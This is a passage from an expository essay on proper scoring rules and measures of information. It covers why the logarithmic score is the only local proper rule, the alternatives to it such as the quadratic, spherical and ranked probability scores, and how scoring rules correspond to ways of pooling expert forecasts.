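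4. Require u to be smooth. It must then have the form A ln q(θ) + B(θ), where A is a positive constant and B is any function of θ.
5. Compare expected utility with and without the experiment. After data y, the scientist expects −A H(θ | y) plus the posterior average of B. Without data, the scientist expects −A H(θ) plus the prior average of B. Averaged over the possible data, the posterior average of B equals the prior average, so the B terms cancel. The expected gain is A times I(θ; y).

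Since A and B don't affect which experiment has the highest expected gain, the scientist can use ln q(θ). An essay with the same title as Bernardo's paper gives the example of a diabetes trial in which the scientist has to decide which doses to test on a limited number of patients. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) notes that researchers in Bayesian experimental design have widely adopted Lindley's criterion.

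Locality is the hardest of the assumptions to defend. It also excludes no scoring rule when θ has only two possible values, because the probability of one fixes the probability of the other, which makes every rule local. Bernardo's argument therefore can't show that the score must be logarithmic for a yes/no question.

Suppose the two answers to a yes/no question are equally likely, and a test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever answer that is. The test result changes the probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2, which reduces the entropy from 0.693 nats to 0.500. The test therefore provides 0.193 nats of information, or 0.278 bits, which is also the growth rate of Kelly's gambler whose wire is right 80% of the time. Kelly showed that inside information raises the best growth rate by the mutual information whatever the odds, provided the bookmaker takes no cut.

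The quadratic rule also measures the test's value. A 50% forecast has a squared error of 0.25 whatever the outcome. With the test, the squared error is 0.04 when the test is right and 0.64 when it is wrong, which averages 0.16. The test therefore reduces the expected squared error by 0.09.

### DeGroot's general measure

Every convex function G defines a measure of expected information,

E[G(posterior)] − G(prior).

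Because G is convex and the posteriors average to the prior, the expected increase in G is never negative. In his 1984 talk *Changes in Utility as Information*, DeGroot starts from a decision problem and, like Haim, takes G to be the highest expected utility under a given belief. If the decision is to report a distribution and the utility is the logarithmic score, the expected increase in G is Lindley's measure. If the decision is to estimate a number with squared-error loss, it is the expected reduction in variance. If the decision is to name the true value, with one point for being right, it is the expected increase in the probability of the most likely value.

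DeGroot adds that we needn't start with a decision problem, because every suitably regular convex G corresponds to one. This undermines the idea that some measures of information don't depend on a utility function. Recent work on experimental design, such as *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026), uses the same equivalence. *Action-BED* (2026) proves that minimising the expected uncertainty under any proper rule is optimal for at least one decision problem.

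The table below applies three of these measures to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. The second 80% test makes its errors independently of the first. The last experiment, from one of DeGroot's examples, gives the answer one time in three and otherwise provides no information.

| Experiment | Gain in nats | Fall in squared error | Rise in chance of a right guess |
|---|---|---|---|
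| First 80% test | 0.193 | 0.090 | 0.300 |
| Second 80% test | 0.126 | 0.042 | 0 |
| Both 80% tests | 0.319 | 0.132 | 0.300 |
| Settles it one time in three | 0.231 | 0.083 | 0.167 |

The logarithmic measure ranks the last experiment above a single 80% test, while the other two measures rank it below. They disagree because neither experiment is sufficient for the other, as with the disagreements between forecasters in the previous section. For someone who only has to guess the answer, a second 80% test doesn't help. If it agrees with the first, the guess stays the same, and if it disagrees, the two answers are equally likely and changing the guess gains nothing.

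In each column, the gains from the first and second tests add up to the gain from both. DeGroot proves that this happens for every convex G. The gain from the first test is the expected G after one test minus the prior G, and the gain from the second is the expected G after two tests minus the expected G after one, so the expected G after one test cancels in the sum. DeGroot cites Lindley's 1956 paper as an example of the mistaken view that only the logarithmic measure has this property.

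Here the measure adds up over two pieces of evidence about one question, whereas in the weekend example it added up over two parts of the question itself, Saturday's weather and Sunday's. Any measure of this kind adds up over the evidence, but the quadratic one does not add up over the parts of a question.

DeGroot also asks how much information a single result contains. A better measure than the change in G uses the new belief to compare the best decision now with the one we would have made without the result. For a scoring rule, this is the divergence D(posterior, prior), which is never negative. The change in G can be negative. Suppose the first test returns yes, so that yes has probability 0.8, and the second returns no, which lowers the probability to 0.5. The entropy rises from 0.500 to 0.693 nats, so the change in G is −0.193 nats. DeGroot objects that such a result is still informative,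 because it shows that our earlier confidence was probably misplaced. The divergence is 0.223 nats. If the second test agrees with the first, the divergence is only 0.081 nats, because we expected agreement. The average over both cases is 0.126 nats, as in the table, so the two measures differ for single results but not in expectation.

An experiment can be more informative than another on average but provide information less often. In DeGroot's example, a measurement x is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 3 under one hypothesis and anywhere from 1 to 4 under the other. A value below 1 or above 3 identifies the true hypothesis, but two-thirds of the time x lies between 1 and 3 and gives no information about which hypothesis is true. Someone who learns only whether x is above 2 always gets some information, under every strictly convex G. Yet the full measurement has at least as much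 expected information under every convex G, because anyone who knows x also knows whether it is above 2.

Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, concludes that the information in an experiment has too many dimensions for one number to capture. Ginebra accepts a broad class of measures that respect sufficiency, and says the choice among them depends on which aspect of the information matters most. Convexity alone therefore gives no reason to prefer the logarithm. Bernardo's locality condition is one possible reason, and additivity over the parts of a question is another. DeGroot mentions a third for continuous quantities, which is that the logarithmic measure stays the same if we describe the unknown differently, for example by the side of a square rather than its area, while the reduction in variance does not.

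### Symmetry

Mutual information is symmetric: the data are worth as much for predicting θ as θ is for predicting the data. This follows from additivity over parts. The expected logarithmic score for an honest forecast of the pair (θ, y) is the same whether we score θ first or y first, so

G(θ) + E[G(y | θ)] = G(y) + E[G(θ | y)].

If we move G(θ) to the right and G(y) to the left, the left side is the gain in predicting y from θ, and the right side is the gain in predicting θ from y.

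Symmetry has a practical use in peer prediction, which pays people for reports that nobody can check, basing the payment on a comparison with other people's reports. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (Aznag, Bowers and colleagues, 2026) considers paying one person according to how much their report improves a forecast of another's. Any proper rule can measure the improvement, and adding noise to the first person's report never increases it, but under some rules adding noise to the second person's report can increase it.

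Suppose two critics rate restaurants. The first reports only whether a restaurant is bad or good, and is always right. The second gives one of four equally common grades, two of them bad and two good. Hearing the first critic's report narrows the second's grade from four possibilities to two. Under the quadratic rule, this raises G from −0.75 to −0.5, so the report is worth 0.25. The second critic's grade reveals the first's report completely, which is worth 0.5 under the same rule. Under the logarithmic rule, both are worth 0.693 nats.

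If the two critics share a payment based on the quadratic value of the first report, the second critic can double it by merging the two bad grades into one and the two good grades into one. This discards information, but the first report then predicts the second perfectly, so its quadratic value rises from 0.25 to 0.5. Its logarithmic value stays at 0.693. In general, neither person can raise the mutual information by adding noise to their own report. The quadratic rule lacks this protection, so Aznag and colleagues conclude that it needs a separate payment formula for each person.

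However, the logarithmic value is harder to pay out. The organiser sees only a sample of reports, and no formula applied to a finite sample averages to the mutual information for every pattern of reports. The quadratic value has such a formula if the number of restaurants can vary. The critics keep rating until the first critic repeats their report for the first restaurant. The organiser pays 1 if the second critic's grades for the first and last restaurants match, and subtracts 1 if their grades for the first two restaurants match. In the example with four grades, the average payment is 0.5 − 0.25, the quadratic value of the first report. Aznag and colleagues also give a faster version that needs three restaurants on average, but a critic who sees how it works can increase the payment by delaying the repeated report.

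## Is the logarithmic score the right rule to use?

With three or more outcomes, the logarithmic rule is the only strictly proper rule that is local, meaning that it scores a forecast solely by the probability given to the outcome that occurred. Anyone who requires locality must therefore use the logarithmic rule, though they can still choose its scale and an added constant. Anyone who wants a symmetric measure of error, or credit for near misses, needs a different rule.

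### Why a local rule must be logarithmic

Suppose s(q, j) = f(q(j)), where f is a function with slope f′. Take a forecaster whose belief p gives every outcome a positive probability. If they report honestly and then move a little probability from outcome 2 to outcome 1, their expected score changes at the rate p(1) f′(p(1)) − p(2) f′(p(2)). Since the honest report is the best one, this rate must be zero:

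p(1) f′(p(1)) = p(2) f′(p(2)).

A third outcome can take up the remaining probability, so p(1) and p(2) can be any two positive numbers with a sum below one. For any x and y between 0 and 1, we can choose a positive z small enough that x + z and y + z are both below one. Then x f′(x) = z f′(z) = y f′(y). So x f′(x) is a constant A, and f(x) = A ln x + B. Strict propriety requires A to be positive. B can differ between outcomes, as in Bernardo's version of the result.

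Emir Shuford, Arthur Albert and Edward Massengill published this theorem in 1966. Their assumption that f has a slope turns out to be unnecessary. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, assumes only that f rises with the probability. Let Δ(x) = f(x + ε) − f(x) be the gain in score from raising a probability of x by a small amount ε. Moving ε from one outcome to another must lower an honest forecaster's expected score, whichever way it moves. McCutcheon derives from this that

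z/(x + ε) · Δ(z) < Δ(x) < (z + ε)/x · Δ(z)

whenever x + z + ε is below one. Both factors approach z/x as ε shrinks, so the gain from a small step is almost inversely proportional to the probability at which the step starts. McCutcheon then divides a longer step into many short ones. Their gains are nearly equal, so the average slope over the longer step is close to the slope over any short piece. The slopes must therefore converge to a limit, which makes f differentiable, and the earlier proof applies.

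A local rule also can't avoid infinite penalties. Suppose the score for an outcome given zero probability were a finite number c. A forecaster who believes outcome 1 has a small probability ε could report zero for it and add ε to outcome 2. This changes outcome 1's contribution to the expected score by ε(c − B − A ln ε), which is positive when ε is small enough. The score for outcome 2 also rises. The forecaster would then gain by misreporting, so c must be minus infinity.

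With two outcomes the theorem rules nothing out, because every rule is then local. The condition on slopes becomes x f′(x) = (1 − x) f′(1 − x), which compares x only with 1 − x. The quadratic rule, f(x) = −2(1 − x)², satisfies this condition because both sides equal 4x(1 − x).

For yes/no events, f need not even be continuous. In McCutcheon's example, with the sign reversed, f(x) is −(1 − x)², with one point subtracted if x is from 1/3 to 2/3 and three points subtracted if x is below 1/3. When a report is raised past 1/3, the jump gains two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. The jump therefore raises the expected score exactly when the chance of the event is above 1/3, so the rule is strictly proper despite the jumps.

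### Local rules for densities

A forecast of a continuous quantity is a density q, and under strict locality the score can depend only on q(x), the density at the outcome x. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012), in *Proper Local Scoring Rules*, also let the score depend on the first m derivatives of q at x. They find new proper rules of this kind for every even m, but none for odd m.

The best-known example has order 2 and comes from a method that Aapo Hyvärinen proposed in 2005 for fitting models. With the sign reversed so that higher is better, the score is

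s(q, x) = ½ (q′(x)/q(x))² − q″(x)/q(x).

Its divergence is half the squared difference between the slopes of ln p and ln q, averaged over the truth p. The rule is strictly proper under suitable conditions at the ends of the range. In the earlier example, where the truth is a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the divergence is 0.281 for a forecast twice as wide and 4.5 for a forecast half as wide. The corresponding values under the logarithmic rule are 0.318 and 0.807. Both rules rank the wide forecast ahead of the narrow one, but here the narrow forecast's divergence is about 16 times as large as the wide one's, compared with about 2.5 times under the logarithmic rule.

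The Hyvärinen score doesn't change when q is multiplied by a constant. All the new rules that Parry and colleagues describe have this property, so people can use them without knowing the normalising constant, which makes the density integrate to one. Suppose measurements follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and unknown mean θ, but an instrument keeps a measurement x only with probability k(x). The normalising constant then depends on θ through an integral, and the maximum likelihood estimate usually has no simple formula. But the best estimate of θ under the Hyvärinen score is the average of x − κ′(x) over the measurements, where κ = ln k.

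The same property can hide large errors in a forecast. If a density has two humps far apart, moving probability from one to the other barely changes the slope of ln q within either. A forecast that splits the probability 90 to 10 can then score almost as well as the correct split of 10 to 90. These rules show that the logarithmic score is unique only under a strict reading of locality, but they are not obvious replacements for it as a measure of forecasting skill.

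### The case for scoring only what happened

Suppose outcome 1 occurs, and two forecasters had given it probabilities of 0.5 and 0.48.

| Forecast | Quadratic | Spherical | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | −0.500 | 0.707 | −0.693 |
| (0.48, 0.26, 0.26) | −0.406 | 0.794 | −0.734 |

The quadratic and spherical rules give the second forecaster a higher score, even though that forecaster gave less probability to what happened. (Without the constant −1, the quadratic scores are 0.50 and 0.594.) For a given probability on the true outcome, both rules give the highest score when the forecaster spreads the rest evenly over the false outcomes.

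It is natural to require that a forecast never score worse than another that gave the outcome less probability. For continuous rules, this requirement is equivalent to locality. If two forecasts gave the outcome the same probability but one scored better, that forecast could be changed to give the outcome slightly less probability and, by continuity, would still score better. With three or more outcomes, the logarithmic rule is therefore the only continuous, strictly proper rule without reversals like the one in the table.

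Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, makes a similar case for continuous quantities. Du calls a rule "implausible" if a forecast can give the outcome r times as much density as another forecast does, however large r is, and still score worse. The quadratic and spherical rules and the continuous ranked probability score are all implausible in this sense. In one of Du's examples, the forecasts are two bell curves with the same centre and standard deviations of 1 and 5. If the outcome is 1.5 units from the centre, the narrow forecast gives it about 1.7 times as much density, but the spherical rule scores the wide one higher. Du also shows that converting forecasts from one variable to another, such as from wind speed to wind power, can change which forecast these rules prefer, but doesn't change the order under the logarithmic rule. Du concludes that evaluations should always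 include the logarithmic score, but doesn't argue for using it alone.

McCutcheon argues for the demand with an example in which one question is never tested. Someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. The outcomes are heads, tails with a six, and tails without a six. Amy's forecast is (0.7, 0.1, 0.2), and Beatrice's is (0.7, 0.15, 0.15). They agree about the coin, but Amy thinks the die has a 1/3 chance of landing six and Beatrice thinks it has a 1/2 chance. The coin lands heads. Under the quadratic rule, Amy scores −0.14 and Beatrice −0.135, so Amy scores lower only because they disagree about a die that nobody rolled.

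The quadratic rule is strictly proper, so it already gives forecasters an incentive to report the probabilities they believe. McCutcheon's objection to it depends on a further premise, that a score should be a fair assessment of a forecast after a single outcome. This premise matters more to a teacher who has to explain a mark than to someone who will average thousands of scores.

McCutcheon also argues from evidence. If we are unsure which of several forecasts gives the true chances, Bayes' rule adjusts our confidence in each in proportion to the probability it gave to what happened. McCutcheon assumes that accuracy should rank forecasts in the same order as this evidential support in every case, so the score can depend only on that probability. The economist Reinhard Selten, who favoured the quadratic rule, acknowledged the logarithm's connection with likelihood but didn't think it was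 enough to recommend the rule.

The philosopher James Joyce has defended an opposing requirement, that the midpoint of two different but equally accurate forecasts should be more accurate than either. No local rule can meet this requirement with three outcomes. If the first outcome occurs, (0.7, 0.1, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) get the same local score as their midpoint, (0.7, 0.15, 0.15). Joyce argued that randomly disturbing someone's beliefs should count as harmful when the disturbance is equally likely to move them towards the truth or away from it. McCutcheon agrees when the disturbance changes the probability of the true outcome, and the logarithmic rule penalises such disturbances on average. But a disturbance that only moves probability between two false outcomes should not be penalised, because it leaves the forecaster just as close to the truth.

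Locality also saves work. A knockout tournament with 64 players has 63 matches and 2⁶³ possible sets of results. To compute the logarithmic score for the whole tournament, an organiser needs only the forecaster's probability for each match as it comes up. The quadratic score for the same forecast depends on the probabilities of all 2⁶³ sets of results.

### Rankings in an exam

Bickel measured how often these differences affect actual rankings, using five years of exams from a decision analysis course at Stanford University. The 1,030 students assigned probabilities to four possible answers on each of 15 questions, and the teachers marked the exams with the logarithmic rule. Bickel recalculated the marks under the other two rules. The rank correlation between total exam scores under the logarithmic rule and those under the quadratic rule was 0.991, and for the spherical rule it was 0.992,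 where 1 means an identical order.

The changes were larger on individual questions. On one, a tenth of the students would have dropped in rank by at least 21% of the class under the quadratic rule. A student could also give the right answer less probability than a classmate and still score at least as well, with a gap of up to 0.14 under the quadratic rule and 0.21 under the spherical rule. On one question, nearly a third of the class would have been in such a pair.

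Bickel concludes that the logarithmic rule is the better choice where rankings matter and people have to accept them. The data support this for single questions, but over 15 questions the three rules gave almost the same ranking. The students also knew that the logarithmic rule would determine their marks, and they might have answered differently under another rule.

### Forecasters who dislike risk

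Even under a strictly proper rule, forecasters who dislike risk will move their reports towards equal probabilities, which narrows the range of scores they might get. Bickel finds that the largest possible distortion is usually smaller under the logarithmic rule than under the other two rules, even though its losses have no limit.

Bickel rescales the rules so that a forecast of equal probabilities scores 0 and a forecast that is certain and right scores 1. The forecaster's utility for a score s is −exp(−s/R), where a larger R means more tolerance for risk. Under the logarithmic rule, the best report is proportional to p(j) raised to the power 1/(1 + b/R), where b is the factor that rescales the rule. With two outcomes, b is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44.

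A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 70% and has R = 10 would report 67.7% under the logarithmic rule, 67.1% under the quadratic rule and 66.7% under the spherical rule. With R = 1, which makes the stakes large relative to the forecaster's risk tolerance, the reports fall to 58.6%, 57.0% and 56.2%.

The logarithmic score's advantage comes partly from the rescaling. The quadratic and spherical scores need larger factors, 2 and 3.41, to span the same range from 0 to 1, and these factors raise the stakes. Bickel notes that the result does not hold for every rescaling, and that the quadratic and spherical rules distort reports less when beliefs are close to 0 or 1. The result also assumes a particular form of utility function. Perhaps more usefully, all three rules distort reports only slightly when the stakes are modest.

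### Infinite penalties

The most common complaint about the logarithmic rule is that a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that happens scores minus infinity, which no later forecasts can make up for. Selten called such a mistake "an unforgivable sin". Shuford, Albert and Massengill shared the complaint and considered their own rule impossible to use in practice, because a teacher can't give a student that score.

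McCutcheon replies that the penalty is easy to avoid and fair to those who incur it. A forecaster who gives an outcome one chance in a trillion loses only about 40 bits if it happens. Someone who truly gives it no chance would bet against it at any odds and keep losing.

Capping the loss would make the rule improper. Suppose an organiser treats every probability below 1% as if it were 1%. Someone who thinks an outcome has a 0.5% chance would then expect a better score by reporting zero and adding the 0.5% to another outcome.

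Selten also objected that the rule is too sensitive to small probabilities. Two forecasts can be arbitrarily close in straight-line distance, yet one can have an enormous expected loss when the other is true. He doubted that anyone has good reason to choose a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ over 10⁻⁵, and thought such a choice shouldn't decide a comparison between theories.

McCutcheon answers with the example of a coin that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of landing neither heads nor tails. If a forecaster puts this chance at 10⁻¹⁰, the expected loss is only about 0.0001 nats per toss, and even at 10⁻⁵⁰ it is about 0.001. To lose one nat per toss on average, the forecaster would have to report a probability of roughly 10⁻⁴³⁰⁰⁰.

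This reply works for averages but not for short records. If the coin lands on its edge during a contest of 100 tosses, the forecaster who gave that outcome a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ loses 115 nats, and the one who gave it 10⁻¹⁰ loses 23. That toss will probably decide the contest, regardless of what the two forecasters knew about heads and tails. Whether one toss should decide it depends on how much the organiser cares about rare events.

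### Near misses

Some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, and a local rule doesn't take this into account. In *Scoring in Context*, Douven imagines three teachers predicting whether a student will get an A, a B or a C. David's probabilities are (0.1, 0.5, 0.4), Emma's are (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) and Frank's are (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). The student gets a C. The logarithmic rule scores all three teachers equally, and the quadratic rule puts Frank first and ties the other two. Yet David seems to have done best, since he put most of his remaining probability on B, the grade next to C.

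If the same numbers were forecasts of which of three candidates would win an election, there would be no reason to prefer David to Emma. Douven concludes that no single rule suits every context, because the right rule depends on whether some false answers are closer to the truth than others and on what the scores are for.

Douven proves that weighting the errors in the quadratic rule by distance from the true outcome, so that errors on distant outcomes count more, always makes the rule improper. With one choice of weights, David would expect to score better by changing his forecast. If he then adopted the new forecast as his belief, he would want to change it again. Repeating this would lead him to about (0.083, 0.833, 0.083), and Emma and Frank would reach the same forecast from their own beliefs. The final forecast depends only on the weights, so anyone who did this would lose all the information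 in their original beliefs.

The ranked probability score avoids this. It is the version of the continuous ranked probability score for ordered categories, and it is strictly proper. With three grades, it averages the squared errors for the events "A" and "A or B". With its sign reversed so that higher is better, the score is −0.185 for David, −0.225 for Frank and −0.305 for Emma, which is the order Douven wanted.

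But this score sometimes favours the forecast that placed its probability farther from the outcome. Suppose one teacher gives an A and a C 50% each and rules out a B, while another gives a B 25% and a C 75%. The student gets a B. Both wrong grades are one step away, and only the second teacher gave the B any chance, yet the first teacher scores higher, at −0.25 against −0.281. Du finds the same behaviour in continuous forecasts with two humps, where the score is best if the outcome lands at the median, even if the forecast gave no probability to values there. Someone who wants credit for near misses needs to decide whether they want a score that behaves this way.

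### Putting correct classifications first

We might also want every forecast that rates the true outcome most likely to score higher than every forecast that rates a different outcome most likely.

With two outcomes, any strictly proper rule that treats them alike gives a higher score to a forecast that ranks the true outcome first than to one that does not, since the true outcome ranks first exactly when its probability is above one-half. No local rule can do this with three outcomes. If outcome 1 occurs, the logarithmic rule scores (0.45, 0.55, 0) above (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) because the first forecast gives outcome 1 more probability, even though only the second ranks it first.

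The quadratic rule orders that pair correctly, scoring the first forecast at −0.54 and the second at −0.605. But it orders other pairs incorrectly. For example, it scores (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) at −0.653 and (0.49, 0.51, 0) higher, at −0.520.

No strictly proper rule for three outcomes can meet the demand if its scores are continuous wherever the true outcome has positive probability. Take the tied forecasts T = (1/2, 1/2, 0) and U = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and suppose outcome 1 occurs. Each has forecasts close to it that rank outcome 1 first and others that don't. Those near T that rank it first must outscore those near U that don't, so by continuity T scores at least as well as U. Exchanging T and U in this argument shows that U scores at least as well as T, so their scores are equal. The same argument shows that they are equal if outcome 2 occurs. Outcome 3 has probability 0 under T, so someone who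 believes T expects the same score from reporting U as from reporting T, which contradicts strict propriety.

Letting the score jump removes the conflict. We can add half a point to the quadratic score whenever the forecaster's most likely outcome occurs, breaking ties in a fixed way. The bonus is itself a proper rule, so the total is strictly proper. Half a point is enough to put every correct classification above every incorrect one, because a forecast that ranks the true outcome first always scores above −1 under the quadratic rule, and one that ranks another outcome first never scores above −0.5. People who insist on correct classification therefore have to give up locality and accept a jump in the score when the leading outcome changes.

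### Symmetric loss and the quadratic rule

The quadratic rule has its own uniqueness theorem. Selten proved in 1998 that it is the only rule, up to scale and a constant, that meets four axioms:

- The order in which we list the outcomes doesn't affect the score.
- Adding an outcome with zero probability doesn't affect the score.
- The rule is strictly proper.
- The expected loss from reporting p when q is true equals the expected loss from reporting q when p is true.

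The logarithmic rule meets the first three. Selten called the fourth neutrality and defended it as fairness between theories. If either p or q is right and we don't know which, the measure of how wrong the other is shouldn't depend on which one is right.

For a yes/no event with a smooth G, we can see why symmetry selects the quadratic rule by using the earlier formula for the divergence as a weighted sum over thresholds. With w(c) = G″(c) and q below p, the two losses are ∫ (p − c) w(c) dc and ∫ (c − q) w(c) dc, both taken from q to p. If they are equal for every p and q, then

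∫ (p + q − 2c) w(c) dc = 0.

Differentiating with respect to p gives ∫ w(c) dc = (p − q) w(p). So the average weight between q and p equals the weight at p, whatever q is. The weight must therefore be the same at every threshold, which gives the quadratic rule.

McCutcheon's reply to neutrality uses two independent events, A with a true probability of 1/4 and B with a true probability of 1/2. One forecaster says 1/2 for A, and another says 1/4 for B. Under the quadratic rule, their expected losses are equal, at 0.125. If each also gives the other event its true probability and knows that the events are independent, we can score them on all four combinations of A and B. Their expected losses then become 0.0625 and 0.078. Under the logarithmic rule, their expected losses are 0.131 and 0.144 whether we score the single events or the combinations. McCutcheon assumes that adding correct beliefs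 shouldn't change a forecaster's loss, so the reply relies on additivity, which is a property of the logarithmic rule but not of the quadratic rule.

Lukits rejects symmetry for a different reason. People often learn something that reduces a probability from a positive number to zero, but raising it from zero is unusual and hard to justify. A measure of the difference between two beliefs should therefore be able to depend on the direction of the change. Lukits also denies that a rule should be neutral between two theories when one makes much stronger claims.

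Lukits does not conclude that the logarithmic rule is the best. Lukits finds locality only weakly plausible, because we may reasonably want to reward forecasters for being uncertain about the outcomes that didn't occur. This preference leads directly to the reversal in the example with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.48, which Lukits accepts as a natural consequence.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues separately that there must be one correct rule. If someone's probabilities break the laws of probability, then under any suitable strictly proper rule, some coherent probabilities would score better whatever happens. But a change that improves the score under one rule may worsen it under another in some outcomes, so without a single correct rule the person may have no clear reason to change. Pettigrew combines this argument with symmetry to support the quadratic rule. Lukits answers that the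 need for a single correct rule is no evidence about which rule is correct, and that a defender of the logarithmic rule could combine the same argument with locality. Lukits seems right, because the argument from uniqueness adds nothing to the case for either rule until we have independent reasons to accept symmetry or locality.

### Reaching the logarithm without locality

Two other lines of work derive the logarithm from assumptions about combining experiments. John Baez and Tobias Fritz proved a theorem about relative entropy (another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence) for finite sets. *A Categorical Characterization of Relative Entropy on Standard Borel Spaces* (Gagné and Panangaden, 2017) extends it to continuous quantities.

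The theorem concerns an observer who takes a measurement that gives partial information about a system, such as whether the day was wet, and has a hypothesis about the full outcome given each reading, such as the chances of rain and snow on a wet day. It assigns each such arrangement a loss between zero and infinity, under four conditions:

- When one measurement follows another, the losses add up.
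- The loss is the average of the losses for the separate readings, weighted by how often each occurs.
- The loss is zero if the hypothesis reproduces the true distribution.
- The loss can't suddenly jump upwards in the limit of a sequence of distributions and hypotheses.

The only losses that meet all four conditions are constant multiples of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Gagné and Panangaden interpret the conditions as requirements on scoring forecasters. Under the first, scoring a forecast in stages must give the same total as scoring it whole. The quadratic rule failed this requirement in the weekend example. The conditions do not include locality, but someone who sees no reason for scores to add up over stages can reject the conclusion.

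A weaker form of additivity leaves more possibilities open. *All you need is log* (Balsubramani, 2026) studies measures of how different several distributions are, under two main requirements. Processing the data must never make the distributions easier to tell apart, and the measures for independent experiments must add up. Repeating an experiment n times then multiplies the measure by n but raises the underlying overlap between the distributions to the power n, and only a logarithm turns that power into multiplication by n.

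For two distributions, these requirements lead to the Rényi divergences and weighted mixtures of them. The Rényi divergence of order t is

R(p, q) = 1/(t − 1) · ln Σ p(j)ᵗ q(j)¹⁻ᵗ,

and it approaches the Kullback–Leibler divergence as t approaches 1. Balsubramani's two requirements therefore explain why a logarithm appears, but they don't select the logarithmic score.

Many members of the family don't correspond to any scoring rule. Under a scoring rule, the difference between the expected losses of two reports is linear in the true probabilities. The Rényi divergence of order 2 doesn't meet this condition. For example, suppose one report gives a 90% chance of rain and another gives 50%. Under this divergence, the 90% report's loss is 0.59 lower than the 50% report's if rain is certain and 1.61 higher if dry weather is certain. If the difference were linear, it would be 0.51 when the true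 chance of rain is 50%, halfway between −0.59 and 1.61. The Kullback–Leibler divergence gives 0.51, but the divergence of order 2 gives 1.02.

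## How does a scoring rule lead to a way of combining forecasts?

A strictly proper scoring rule gives a way to combine forecasts by averaging how much each expert stands to gain or lose from each outcome. The quadratic rule gives the ordinary average of the probabilities, and the logarithmic rule gives a geometric average. Anyone who reports the combined forecast is sure to score at least as well as the experts do on average. But the combined forecast may not be the probability that the experts' evidence supports, because that depends on how their evidence overlaps.

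### Why ranking the experts is not enough

DeGroot gives an example of two experts who only report a probability of ¼ or ¾. The table shows how often each pair of forecasts occurs.

| First expert | Second expert | Probability | Does the event happen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | ¼ | 1/16 | Always |
| ¼ | ¾ | 3/16 | Never |
| ¾ | ¼ | 3/16 | Never |
| ¾ | ¾ | 9/16 | Always |

Both experts are calibrated. The first says ¼ with probability 1/16 + 3/16 = 4/16. The event happens in only the first of those two cases, so its probability when the expert says ¼ is (1/16) / (4/16) = ¼. When the expert says ¾, its probability is (9/16) / (12/16) = ¾. The same is true of the second expert because the table is symmetric.

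The two experts use each forecast equally often, so they tie under every scoring rule. Someone who hears only one expert gives the event a probability of ¼ or ¾, but hearing both reveals whether it will happen.

We need the joint probabilities to know whether a second forecast adds information to the first. DeGroot and Fienberg prove that forecaster A is sufficient for the pair A and B exactly when the chance of rain given both forecasts always equals the chance given A's forecast alone. In the example, each expert is sufficient for the other, but neither is sufficient for the pair.

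Picking one of two calibrated forecasters at random each day doesn't help either. The resulting forecasts are calibrated, but DeGroot and Fienberg show that they are at least as refined as A's only if B's are too. To do better than both forecasters, we have to use both of their forecasts each day.

Sometimes no formula can recover what experts know together from their forecasts alone. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives an example in which two experts each see one of two independent random bits, and an event happens if the bits differ. The two bits together determine whether the event happens, but each expert always reports 50%, whichever bit they see.

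### Linear and logarithmic pooling

Suppose m experts report forecasts p_1, …, p_m. We give them weights w_1, …, w_m, which are nonnegative, add up to one and reflect how much we trust each expert. The two best-known ways of combining, or pooling, the forecasts are:

- Linear pooling: p*(j) = Σ w_i p_i(j)
- Logarithmic pooling: p*(j) = c Π p_i(j)^(w_i)

The sum and the product run over the experts, and c is the number that makes the pooled probabilities add up to one. A linear pool is a weighted average, and a logarithmic pool is a weighted geometric average.

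In one of Neyman's examples, one expert gives sun, cloud and rain probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4%, and another gives 75%, 5% and 20%. With equal weights, the linear pool is 67.5%, 20.5% and 12%. As odds, the forecasts are 15:9:1 and 15:1:4, and the logarithmic pool is their geometric average, 15:3:2, or 75%, 15% and 10%.

The logarithmic pool gives more weight than the linear pool to an expert who considers an outcome nearly impossible. Suppose a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert finds nothing under the first bed and gives the beds probabilities of 0.04%, 49.98% and 49.98%. Another finds nothing under the second bed and gives 49.98%, 0.04% and 49.98%. The linear pool gives the third bed only 49.98%, while the logarithmic pool gives it 94.6%, which is much closer to what one would conclude from both searches.

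For a yes/no event, logarithmic pooling averages the experts' log-odds, ln(x/(1 − x)), where x is an expert's probability for the event. By Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence changes the log-odds by an amount that measures its strength. If the experts all started from the same belief, the pooled forecast is therefore what someone with that starting belief would conclude from evidence of the experts' average strength.

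### From a scoring rule to a pooling rule

For a yes/no event, the slope of G at a forecast is the score if the event happens minus the score if it doesn't. At 70%, the slope is 0.8 under the quadratic rule and 0.847 under the logarithmic rule. With more than two outcomes, the difference between any two entries of the gradient g(q) is the difference between the scores for those two outcomes.

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, call g the exposure function, borrowing a term from finance for how much someone stands to gain or lose from each possible outcome. Their method, quasi-arithmetic pooling, averages the experts' exposures and finds the forecast p* that has the average exposure:

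g(p*) = Σ w_i g(p_i).

Only the differences between the entries of g matter, so the two sides of the equation may differ by a constant added to every entry. At most one forecast satisfies the equation. Under the quadratic rule, one always exists. Under the logarithmic rule, one exists if every expert gives every outcome a positive probability.

For the quadratic rule, the entries of g(q) are 2q(j). The equation becomes 2p*(j) = Σ w_i 2p_i(j), and dividing by 2 gives the linear pool.

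For the logarithmic rule, the entries are ln q(j) + 1, so the equation becomes

ln p*(j) = Σ w_i ln p_i(j) + constant.

Taking exponentials turns the sum into the product Π p_i(j)^(w_i) and the constant into the factor c, which gives the logarithmic pool. Neyman and Roughgarden believe they were the first to notice that the two most-studied scoring rules correspond to the two most-studied pooling methods.

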